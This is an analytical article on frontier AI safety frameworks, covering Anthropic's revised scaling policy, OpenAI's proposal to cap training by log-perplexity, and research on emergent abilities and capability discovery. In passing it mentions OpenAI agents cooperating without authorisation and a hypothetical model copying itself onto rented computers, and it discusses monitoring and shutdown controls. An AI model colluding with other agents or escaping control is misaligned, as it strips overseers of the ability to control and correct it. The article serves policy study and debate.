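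When Anthropic announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it said its old thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments or competitors to act.

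Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that it might be unable on its own to provide the safeguards for later thresholds. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

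Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post expressing his personal views. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down on its own, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a severe penalty for crossing a threshold can lead developers to measure capabilities less honestly. Koessler and colleagues saw the same danger in risk estimates.

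Williams and Freund object in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and regulators in a way that a report probably won't. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and omits significant information.

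Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors went ahead without equivalent ones, and they doubted that the company would ever have paused. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it is likely to break.

Version 3.0 gives Anthropic more room to act on unlisted dangers but adds hardly any obligations. Each report must state how the company chose the threats it assessed, so readers can ask what is missing. The report has to cover only the threats in the policy, though Anthropic can add others. The wording is even narrower for models that only Anthropic's staff use. A report must include such a model if it poses significant extra risk, but a footnote limits this to risks from the listed thresholds. Anthropic therefore would not have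 to include an internal model just because it was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same main parts.

### The case for a fixed rule

The older approach relies on what Karnofsky and others call if-then commitments, which require a developer to have specified safeguards in place if its model has a specified ability. The developer doesn't have to predict when the ability will arrive. It can continue working until a test gives a warning, and its staff know beforehand which safeguards they will have to build.

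Karnofsky helped METR develop such policies in 2023, and he still thinks they can work well. His best example is Anthropic's defence against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. It required researchers to build better filters, engineers to run them cheaply in products, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a public commitment that made everyone responsible for it.

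He thinks the commitment worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The higher thresholds required protection against state attackers, possibly within two years, and he saw no plausible way to provide it without drastically slowing development. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that models didn't reach the threshold. He concludes that a rigid commitment helps when its writers have anticipated the future well, but can otherwise misdirect effort.

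People who distrust AI companies want rigid rules because they expect a company under commercial pressure to find a justification for moving a flexible one. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a binding rule would have prevented the question.

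Binding a company to a rule written today is better than leaving it free if, when the time comes, the rule is more likely to require the right action than the company is to choose it. Karnofsky has become less confident that such a rule would require the right action, while the companies' harsher critics think the companies are unlikely to choose it themselves. Both could be right, in which case neither a fixed rule nor the company's discretion offers much protection.

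A capability threshold requires nothing for an unlisted danger, so the company has discretion over that danger however rigid its other rules are. The possibility of unforeseen dangers is therefore a good argument for adding an open-ended duty, but a weaker one for loosening the rules on dangers the company already understands. Anthropic could in principle have both kept its promise to pause over biological weapons and published broad risk reports. Karnofsky considered such a combination but rejected it because he thought staff would be caught between two incompatible plans, and that Anthropic could describe risks more honestly if reaching a particular conclusion didn't carry an unreasonable penalty.

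A company can also commit to a procedure without specifying the danger. The rule to retest after six months did this, because it didn't require anyone to predict what would appear. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a given level of ability, or guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for safety goals. Such rules can't guarantee a good decision, but a company can't satisfy them by deciding that a surprising ability falls outside its definitions.

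Wording matters more when a framework is legally enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" emerging risks is almost impossible to break, whereas it is easy to check whether a company has kept a promise to test every six months. Companies that fear a fine therefore have a reason to make vague promises, unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain.

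### Allowing for threats nobody understands

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic objection to the frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their essay, which gives only their own views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a careful person avoids the mines that a detector finds, works on a better detector, and allows for mines that no detector can yet find. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that most attempted the first task, some made progress on the second, and the third was largely absent.

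Collman and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic promised to show that it was overlooking no substantial threat, yet it left out persuasion, which it acknowledged might be dangerous in highly persuasive models, because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept a well-supported argument that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below some number. They don't accept ignorance as a reason to leave the risk out, since a poorly understood danger should increase the estimate of total risk.

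One proposal is for each company to estimate the total risk from known and unknown causes, before and after safeguards, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefit. The estimate would include the chance that the company has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability and the chance that it has failed to detect one. The proposal cites NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

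It is hard to estimate the probability of a danger that nobody has described. NASA can study its engines and valves, while an AI company would have to guess at unknown abilities. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is better than no estimate, because leaving the risk out treats it as zero. A company could start with what its own earlier frameworks missed. OpenAI's first framework had no category for scheming, and its second had no threshold for unauthorised cooperation among agents. Two important omissions in under three years don't yield a precise probability, but they make it hard to defend an estimate close to zero for the next few models.

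Evaluators couldn't work out what to test from a number, but they could use it to decide how much margin to leave elsewhere, for instance by isolating every new model more strictly than its scores require. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to show that further scaling is reckless, and they believe that creating superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. A reader who doesn't share that belief can still accept their narrower point that a list of foreseeable threats isn't an estimate of total risk.

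### Planning the response

Governments could avoid part of this problem by preparing for what they would have to do in a crisis instead of predicting which crisis will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach from defence and disaster planning. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as shutting down a data centre, not an AI model's skills.

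One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off. The same powers would help if a model escaped through a skill that nobody had named.

The method has three steps:

1. Planners choose varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they use three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. This keeps them from choosing only the scenarios they find most familiar. Twelve of 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise had concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capacities.
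2. They rate each government capacity against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it, then score its effectiveness *E* and its harmful side effects *X* from 1 to 3.
3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capacity's score is the number of scenarios in which it applies, *E* is at least 2 and *X* is at most 2.

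In a pilot, the capacities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, a government could start building them before its officials agree on which danger is most likely or whether a model has crossed a threshold. The ability to contain an AI system already in use ranked first under a rule that counted only decisive measures. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capacities rated, so a single missing capacity could make the whole response fail.

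These results are only an illustration. Mengesha and colleagues had their own team rate 13 of the 65 capacities, each at most twice. The scenarios also come from four familiar classes of threat, so the method still depends partly on a list. A danger outside all four might need a capacity that nobody had included. Britain prepared for years for an influenza pandemic, but those plans worked badly against COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

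Still, a list of responses can be shorter and stay useful longer than a list of dangers, because many dangers call for the same few actions. OpenAI's central control can stop a research model within 35 seconds, whatever the model has done. It would have been useful in July 2026 against agents that were cooperating, which no threshold covered, but only if someone had been watching them.

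## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by prediction error

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on AI training that does not depend on a list of dangers. AI companies would agree not to train models past a certain level of log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The companies would use other measures alongside log-perplexity. He hopes a first limit would lead to a framework for setting later ones.

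In Pachocki's account, pre-training gives a model abilities that nobody chose, and developers then use prompting and further training to bring some of them out. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pre-training. If he is right, a company can track the main source of these surprises by measuring how far pre-training has advanced, even though it can't tell what they will be.

### How the measure works

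At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The examiner records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all *n* tokens in the test:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

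OpenAI published its figures for models from GPT-3.5 onward. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, kept out of its training data. The table lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. The second and third columns assume natural logarithms, and the third gives the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token.

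| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
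| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT model and one that produces new mathematics. For the last row, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

### The mathematics results

Pachocki's main example of a sudden ability is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting solutions, one after another, to questions its researchers had long thought about.

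Other companies' models made similar advances around the same time. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Google had results too. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published its models' log-perplexity, so outsiders can't check whether their models improved at a similar level of error.

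People had named this ability and had a test that revealed it, but they had not forecast it. OpenAI could see the prediction error falling, but Pachocki admits it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, says nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

The lower error may not have caused the jump, either. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but notes that many things about the models improve over time, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence of causation. OpenAI may have changed the later training along with the base model. Some of the suddenness could also come from scoring, since a proof with one serious gap doesn't solve the problem.

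Pachocki worries most about a similar jump in AI research. He thinks models could produce many improvements to pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027. Those improvements would lower the error further, and the resulting models would be better at finding the next improvements. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' error during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but not enough for safety research to keep up with pre-training at full speed.

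### Knowing when but not what

Suppose companies agree on a limit of 0.70. During pre-training, a model's error falls as it sees more text, and the company can measure it at regular intervals. As the error approaches 0.70, the company must stop training unless it has reached the monitoring milestone. The company needs only the general expectation that a large enough fall in error will bring a new ability, as earlier falls did. Nobody needs to know whether that ability will be in biology, persuasion or an area that doesn't have a name yet.

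More efficient training can make a model more capable without extra compute. A limit on prediction error also catches such a model, because its error will usually be lower. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal comments appear in thezvi's post, considers prediction error a much better measure than compute, though he is unsure that it is the right one for setting the pace of development.

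The limit can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. OpenAI's models advanced in hacking and mathematics over the same range of prediction error, so a limit that delayed progress in hacking would also have delayed progress in mathematics. A company that wanted to continue could argue that the limit was holding back medical research because of a danger nobody could describe. Pachocki's answer is to tie the limit to monitoring, which could be useful whatever the ability turns out to be.

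That answer depends on somebody showing that the monitoring works. Researchers can test a monitor on kinds of misbehaviour they already know, such as sabotage or cheating on a test, but they have no examples of kinds they haven't thought of. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as prediction error falls. If a company reaches a milestone with today's models, the result might therefore not hold for the models the milestone was meant to permit.

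His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear. Users find something new in almost any stronger model, and any of it could be taken as confirmation. A better test would be to compare models from different companies that have the same prediction error. If they had similar abilities after similar training, there would be more reason to trust the measure.

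### The research on loss and ability

The *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) made a version of the argument ten years earlier. It expected that chatbots with low enough perplexity would write coherent stories and reason consistently, quite probably within the year. It also noted that nobody could tell what kind of common-sense reasoning such a network would have. The prediction was right about the direction of progress but too early, as ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

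Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and almost the same design. They varied the amount of training text and the size of the models, which ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They then compared each model's pre-training loss (its average prediction error) with its scores on 12 tests.

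They found that models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time matched a large one trained briefly. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model guessed until its loss dropped to about 2.2, and only then did scores begin to climb. Du and colleagues describe the second pattern as

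score above guessing = *f*(*L*) if *L* < *η*, and 0 otherwise,

where *L* is the loss, *η* is the tipping point and *f* rises as *L* falls. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

To check whether the scoring method had created the jump, they rescored the two examination tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with continuous measures. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer still stayed flat until the tipping point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option question by giving each option 25%. This meant the models were still guessing, but with less overconfidence.

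The four tests provide narrower evidence than their number suggests, because two are English and Chinese examinations and the other two are a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation. The researchers applied the continuous measures only to the examinations, so a scoring effect could still explain part of the jump on the word problems.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) looked for the same pattern in small models that predict artificial sequences. Larger models needed fewer training examples than smaller ones to learn to resume a sequence they had seen earlier, but nearly all the models gained the ability at a similar loss. In one comparison, a model labelled "tiny" gained it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, one explanation later researchers have proposed for such tipping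 points is that parts of the network that memorise examples compete with parts that learn general rules, and the latter eventually dominate.

Other results limit how far the finding generalizes. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which models with equal loss performed differently after fine-tuning because their designs differed, and one in which low perplexity did not guarantee good performance when the training text changed. They also warn that larger models may have no new tipping points. Their study therefore supports Pachocki's claim that loss tracks ability within one family of models, but it gives much less support to his expectation that something will happen between 0.68 and 0.70, because nobody can locate a tipping point before a model has passed it.

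### Comparing one company's figure with another's

One weakness Pachocki lists is that the measure is hard to compare between models. Part of the difficulty comes from the tokenizer. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total error of 200. If the first company's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity (average error per token) of 0.80. If the second company's tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens, its model scores 1.00. Under a limit of 0.90, only the first company would have to stop.

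This problem has a simple solution. Dividing the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens gives

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2),

which comes to about 0.29 for both models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure for future comparisons, in a statement that thezvi reproduces.

Microsoft also gave the first direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the two figures need no conversion. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case and said the industry would need other texts.

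Choosing those texts is harder than correcting for the tokenizer. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, explains that perplexity depends heavily on how closely the test text resembles the training data. If the test text gets into the training data, the model can memorise it, and perplexity can fall almost to 1. Pachocki, for example, says code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

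Publishing a common text would let everyone check the figures, but copies would spread across the internet and into later training data. Keeping the text secret would avoid that, but outsiders could not check anything. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's current figures either, because they come from internal code.

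A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to want a high prediction error, when they normally want a low one. A company could, for example, train its model on less code, so that the model predicts OpenAI's code badly but keeps its other abilities. An independent body could make this harder by choosing new test texts from many fields after training.

### Abilities that don't lower the error

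The measure covers only the base model, and much of the recent progress happened after pre-training. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi observes that the company's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in between, so a limit on log-perplexity would have missed that advance, as the limits on training compute did.

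Pachocki could reply that GPT-4 already had the underlying ability to reason productively in steps, which OpenAI noticed and developed training to bring out. On this view, prediction error measures how much ability a model has for later methods to bring out, so a limit on the error restricts what those methods can achieve. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the limit less useful as a warning. GPT-4 would have been within the limit when OpenAI trained it, and developers could have gone on finding new abilities in models like it for years. This is presumably why the proposal includes other measurements.

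An overconfident model causes a different problem. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that a more accurate model can have the higher error. These Google DeepMind researchers wrote some ten months before Pachocki's proposal, and their subject is choosing between models. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*:

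log-perplexity = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence scores 0.50, while one that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence scores 0.70 because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second model is more capable but would appear further from a limit.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can have a low average prediction error and still give a wrong answer. Their example is a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. If it copies some very long string with great confidence, changing one digit barely affects its output, so it copies the altered string incorrectly. Suppose it gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% at 999 positions and 0.1% at the altered one. Its log-perplexity on the incorrect copy is then about 0.008, close to the perfect score of zero.

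In a third test, they trained a small model to detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and measured its prediction error and accuracy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, accuracy was higher when error was lower (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the relationship reversed, and the most accurate version had one of the highest prediction errors.

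These results don't refute the proposal. OpenAI's test text probably resembles some of the code its models train on, and the researchers found that error tracks accuracy well when the test text resembles the training data. Pachocki also doesn't claim that a low error makes a model accurate on any given question. The reversal on longer strings is more troubling, because an unexpected ability may well involve material unlike the training data.

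### Measuring the size of a leap

Nobody knows how low the prediction error can go. Even a perfect predictor would make some mistakes, because a programmer could reasonably have written the next line in several ways. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach this minimum, while each small reduction in error brings a larger increase in intelligence.

How much progress a given drop in error represents depends on the floor. Suppose a company's next model lowers its error from 0.76 to 0.70. The new model has removed 13% of the error that anyone could remove if the floor is 0.30, but more than a third if the floor is 0.60. In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon tried to estimate how unpredictable English text is to people, and the 2016 review quotes his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a more than twofold difference. The floor for OpenAI's code may be very different.

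Log-perplexity is also an average, so two models with almost the same score can have different abilities. The levels of 0.80 and 0.76 in Pachocki's account are only 0.04 apart. One model could achieve a fall of that size by making every correct token about 4% more likely, which few users would notice. Another could achieve it by improving on only one token in a hundred, if the probability of those tokens rose from 1% to 50%. If those tokens were the decisive steps in proofs, the second model could do mathematics that the first could not.

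Any measure of progress in AI has a version of this problem. A temperature rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as one from 20 to 30, but no measure of a model's ability has equal steps in that sense. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may take less improvement than going from 90% to 95%. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests, but the size of its steps depends on the curve its researchers assume relates ability to score.

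METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On that measure, the increase from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, yet few people would call Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than everything before it. The same models can therefore follow a steep curve on one measure and a straight line on another, and neither is enough to establish whether the latest model was a leap.

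The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact, a concern Thezvi attributes to Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Thezvi doubts it, but notes that the held-out text is small, as OpenAI admits. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and that the curve may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into longer pieces, the curve would understate progress since GPT-4. It would overstate progress if text resembling the test had entered later models' training data. Microsoft's result suggests that another company can reach a similar level on the same text, but a single figure can't confirm the shape of the curve.

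A single limit can still work despite most of these objections because it requires only that models with lower error are usually more capable. A series of evenly spaced limits also requires that equal drops in error bring similar gains in capability. But if each limit were 0.05 below the last, the first few steps might bring little and a later one might bring several new abilities at once. Companies could instead choose each limit after studying the models that reached the previous one, which is slower but doesn't require that assumption.

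### Who would set and check the limits

PYMNTS reported that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, returned to the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. One principle they propose is changing limits on how far superintelligent AI exceeds people, since even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The other is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

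Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to combine it with other evaluations. They agree with Pachocki that the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitoring. Perplexity also resembles IQ in a way they may not have intended, since IQ scores rank people, but equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability.

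Diario TI notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if a company didn't. The essay also gives governments no particular role. Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan that relies on law instead of an agreement among companies. Public agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block their training or release. He welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one. His plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a "much more capable" model to develop its successor, so someone would have to decide how large an increase in capability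 qualifies.

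## Methods for finding abilities nobody listed

With a limit on prediction error, a company would know when to stop and look, but it would still need a way to find any new ability. Researchers have tried letting AI models invent the tests, estimating how much a set of tests has missed, comparing a new model's internals with an older one's, and giving skilled people time to explore. A rule can require any of these searches, but it is harder to write a rule for responding to what they find, because the rule-writer must decide in advance what kind of finding counts.

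### Letting one model invent the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one AI model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and shows the scientist a random sample.
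2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks, written as code that includes the instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with them.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, reasoning in writing. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the task to the archive.

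With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. It also failed some very easy tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it did not replace "dog".

Lu and colleagues then asked people recruited online to review the tasks and GPT-4o's answers. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks mostly matched the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult, where a new ability is most likely to appear.

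In one of the successes the researchers chose to display, GPT-4o's description was inconsistent. The task gave three views of an object five units tall with a pointed top three units high. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid three units high, then gave its total height as five without explaining the other two units.

About 20% of the scientist's proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the run, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that they had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. It may also mean that the filter is loose, since an inventive scientist can always think of another task. When they made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups for the same GPT-4o, so the number of discoveries depends heavily on which model is the scientist. The researchers recommend using several scientist models.

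The scientist model doesn't need training data about the model it examines. GPT-4o found new weaknesses in a version of Llama 3 released nine months after GPT-4o's training data ended. But the experiments used only written tasks with a single reply, so this version of the method could not have found the unauthorised cooperation among OpenAI's agents, which developed over days and involved many copies of a model.

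Later work has kept the basic design. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar archive and asks a model whether each proposal is interestingly new compared with its three nearest neighbours. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search that divides possible questions into branches and explores the promising ones further. It groups mistakes into recurring types and reports a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks reveal. However, it looks for weaknesses rather than the strengths that safety thresholds usually concern.

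An unconfirmed finding from such a search is a poor basis for triggering a rule. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalRx* that searching through enough explanations will turn up appealing patterns that don't survive a proper test. If each of 1,330 tasks had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 66 would look like discoveries by chance.

One system that diagnoses and repairs a model's failures requires the investigator to write down a claim before testing it. The record specifies which cases the claim covers, the direction of the expected effect, how large it must be and which statistical test to use. The system then locks the record, runs the test and labels the claim supported, refuted or inconclusive. By default, it may run the test on the same cases that suggested the claim, which weakens the check, but users can keep a separate set for testing.

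When automated search finds a surprising ability, evaluators could write a test for it, fix the pass mark and try the model on fresh cases. A company could base a rule on the result, but by then somebody would have listed the ability. Automated search therefore leads to new rules, and its main advantage is speed. A company could have a new test within days if its policy let staff add one without rewriting the whole framework.

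### Estimating what a search has missed

Evaluators who have stopped finding new abilities want to know whether they have found most of them. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since at least 1953, when I. J. Good published a method that came out of his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the method as a standard tool for estimating probabilities.

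Suppose evaluators try 500 probes, each of which reveals one ability, and 20 of those abilities turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next probe reveals a new ability ≈ (abilities seen exactly once) / (number of probes) = 20/500 = 4%.

This works because the next probe is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 500 already run. Of those 500, 20 each showed an ability that appeared in none of the others, so the next probe has about a 4% chance of showing a new ability.

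The estimate can be far off when there are few probes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for *n* probes:

|true chance − estimate| ≤ 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*), with probability at least 1 − *γ*.

With 500 probes and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 23 percentage points, so the evaluators can conclude only that the true chance is below about 27%. Lowering the bound to one point would take roughly 257,000 probes. The usual error is much smaller than the bound, which has to hold however common or rare the abilities are.

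Evaluators may also want to know how many new abilities further probing would reveal. If *f*₁ abilities have appeared once, *f*₂ twice and so on, and the evaluators plan *t* times as many further probes, the Good-Toulmin estimate is

new abilities ≈ *t*·*f*₁ − *t*²·*f*₂ + *t*³·*f*₃ − …

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimate works well up to *t* = 1, which doubles the sample, but can become unstable beyond that. Each ability already seen adds one to the estimate or subtracts one from it at *t* = 1, but an ability seen ten times subtracts 1,024 at *t* = 2.

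Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version, which gives the later terms less weight, to estimate how much language models know but haven't said. They asked nine models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times each. They kept only the theorems they could find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical references, merged different names for the same one, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. Six of the results were:

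| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than its predecessor, but more of them were rare, so its estimated total was higher. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three quarters of the data and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the check extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the totals in the table extrapolate to a hundred times.

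The table's estimate for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters is more than six times the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because Claude kept naming the same famous theorems, not because it knows fewer. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, and asking for more theorems at once, raised both the number seen and the estimated total. The estimate therefore applies only to the kind of probe used. An estimate based on 500 chemistry questions doesn't cover hacking, and one based on short answers doesn't cover what the model could do with tools and a whole day to work.

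Naming a theorem is also much simpler than having an ability. Li and colleagues point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it, and that even counting the proof techniques a model uses would be hard to automate. Evaluators also have to decide when two results count as the same ability. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Good-Turing estimate to track how much its sampling has missed, and groups items by the words they share. This method counts paraphrases as separate items, which inflates the number of items seen once, so the paper treats its figures as upper limits. Evaluators would inflate their estimate in the same way if they counted a fraudulent email and a fraudulent text message as two abilities.

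The 20% novelty rate in the experiment by Lu and colleagues is not a Good-Turing estimate. That formula assumes independent probes drawn from a fixed source, but their scientist model chose probes to avoid repeating earlier ones.

A falling rate of discovery can mislead too, because discoveries slow down as the common items run out, even when a great many rare ones remain. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how two statisticians treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used in them.

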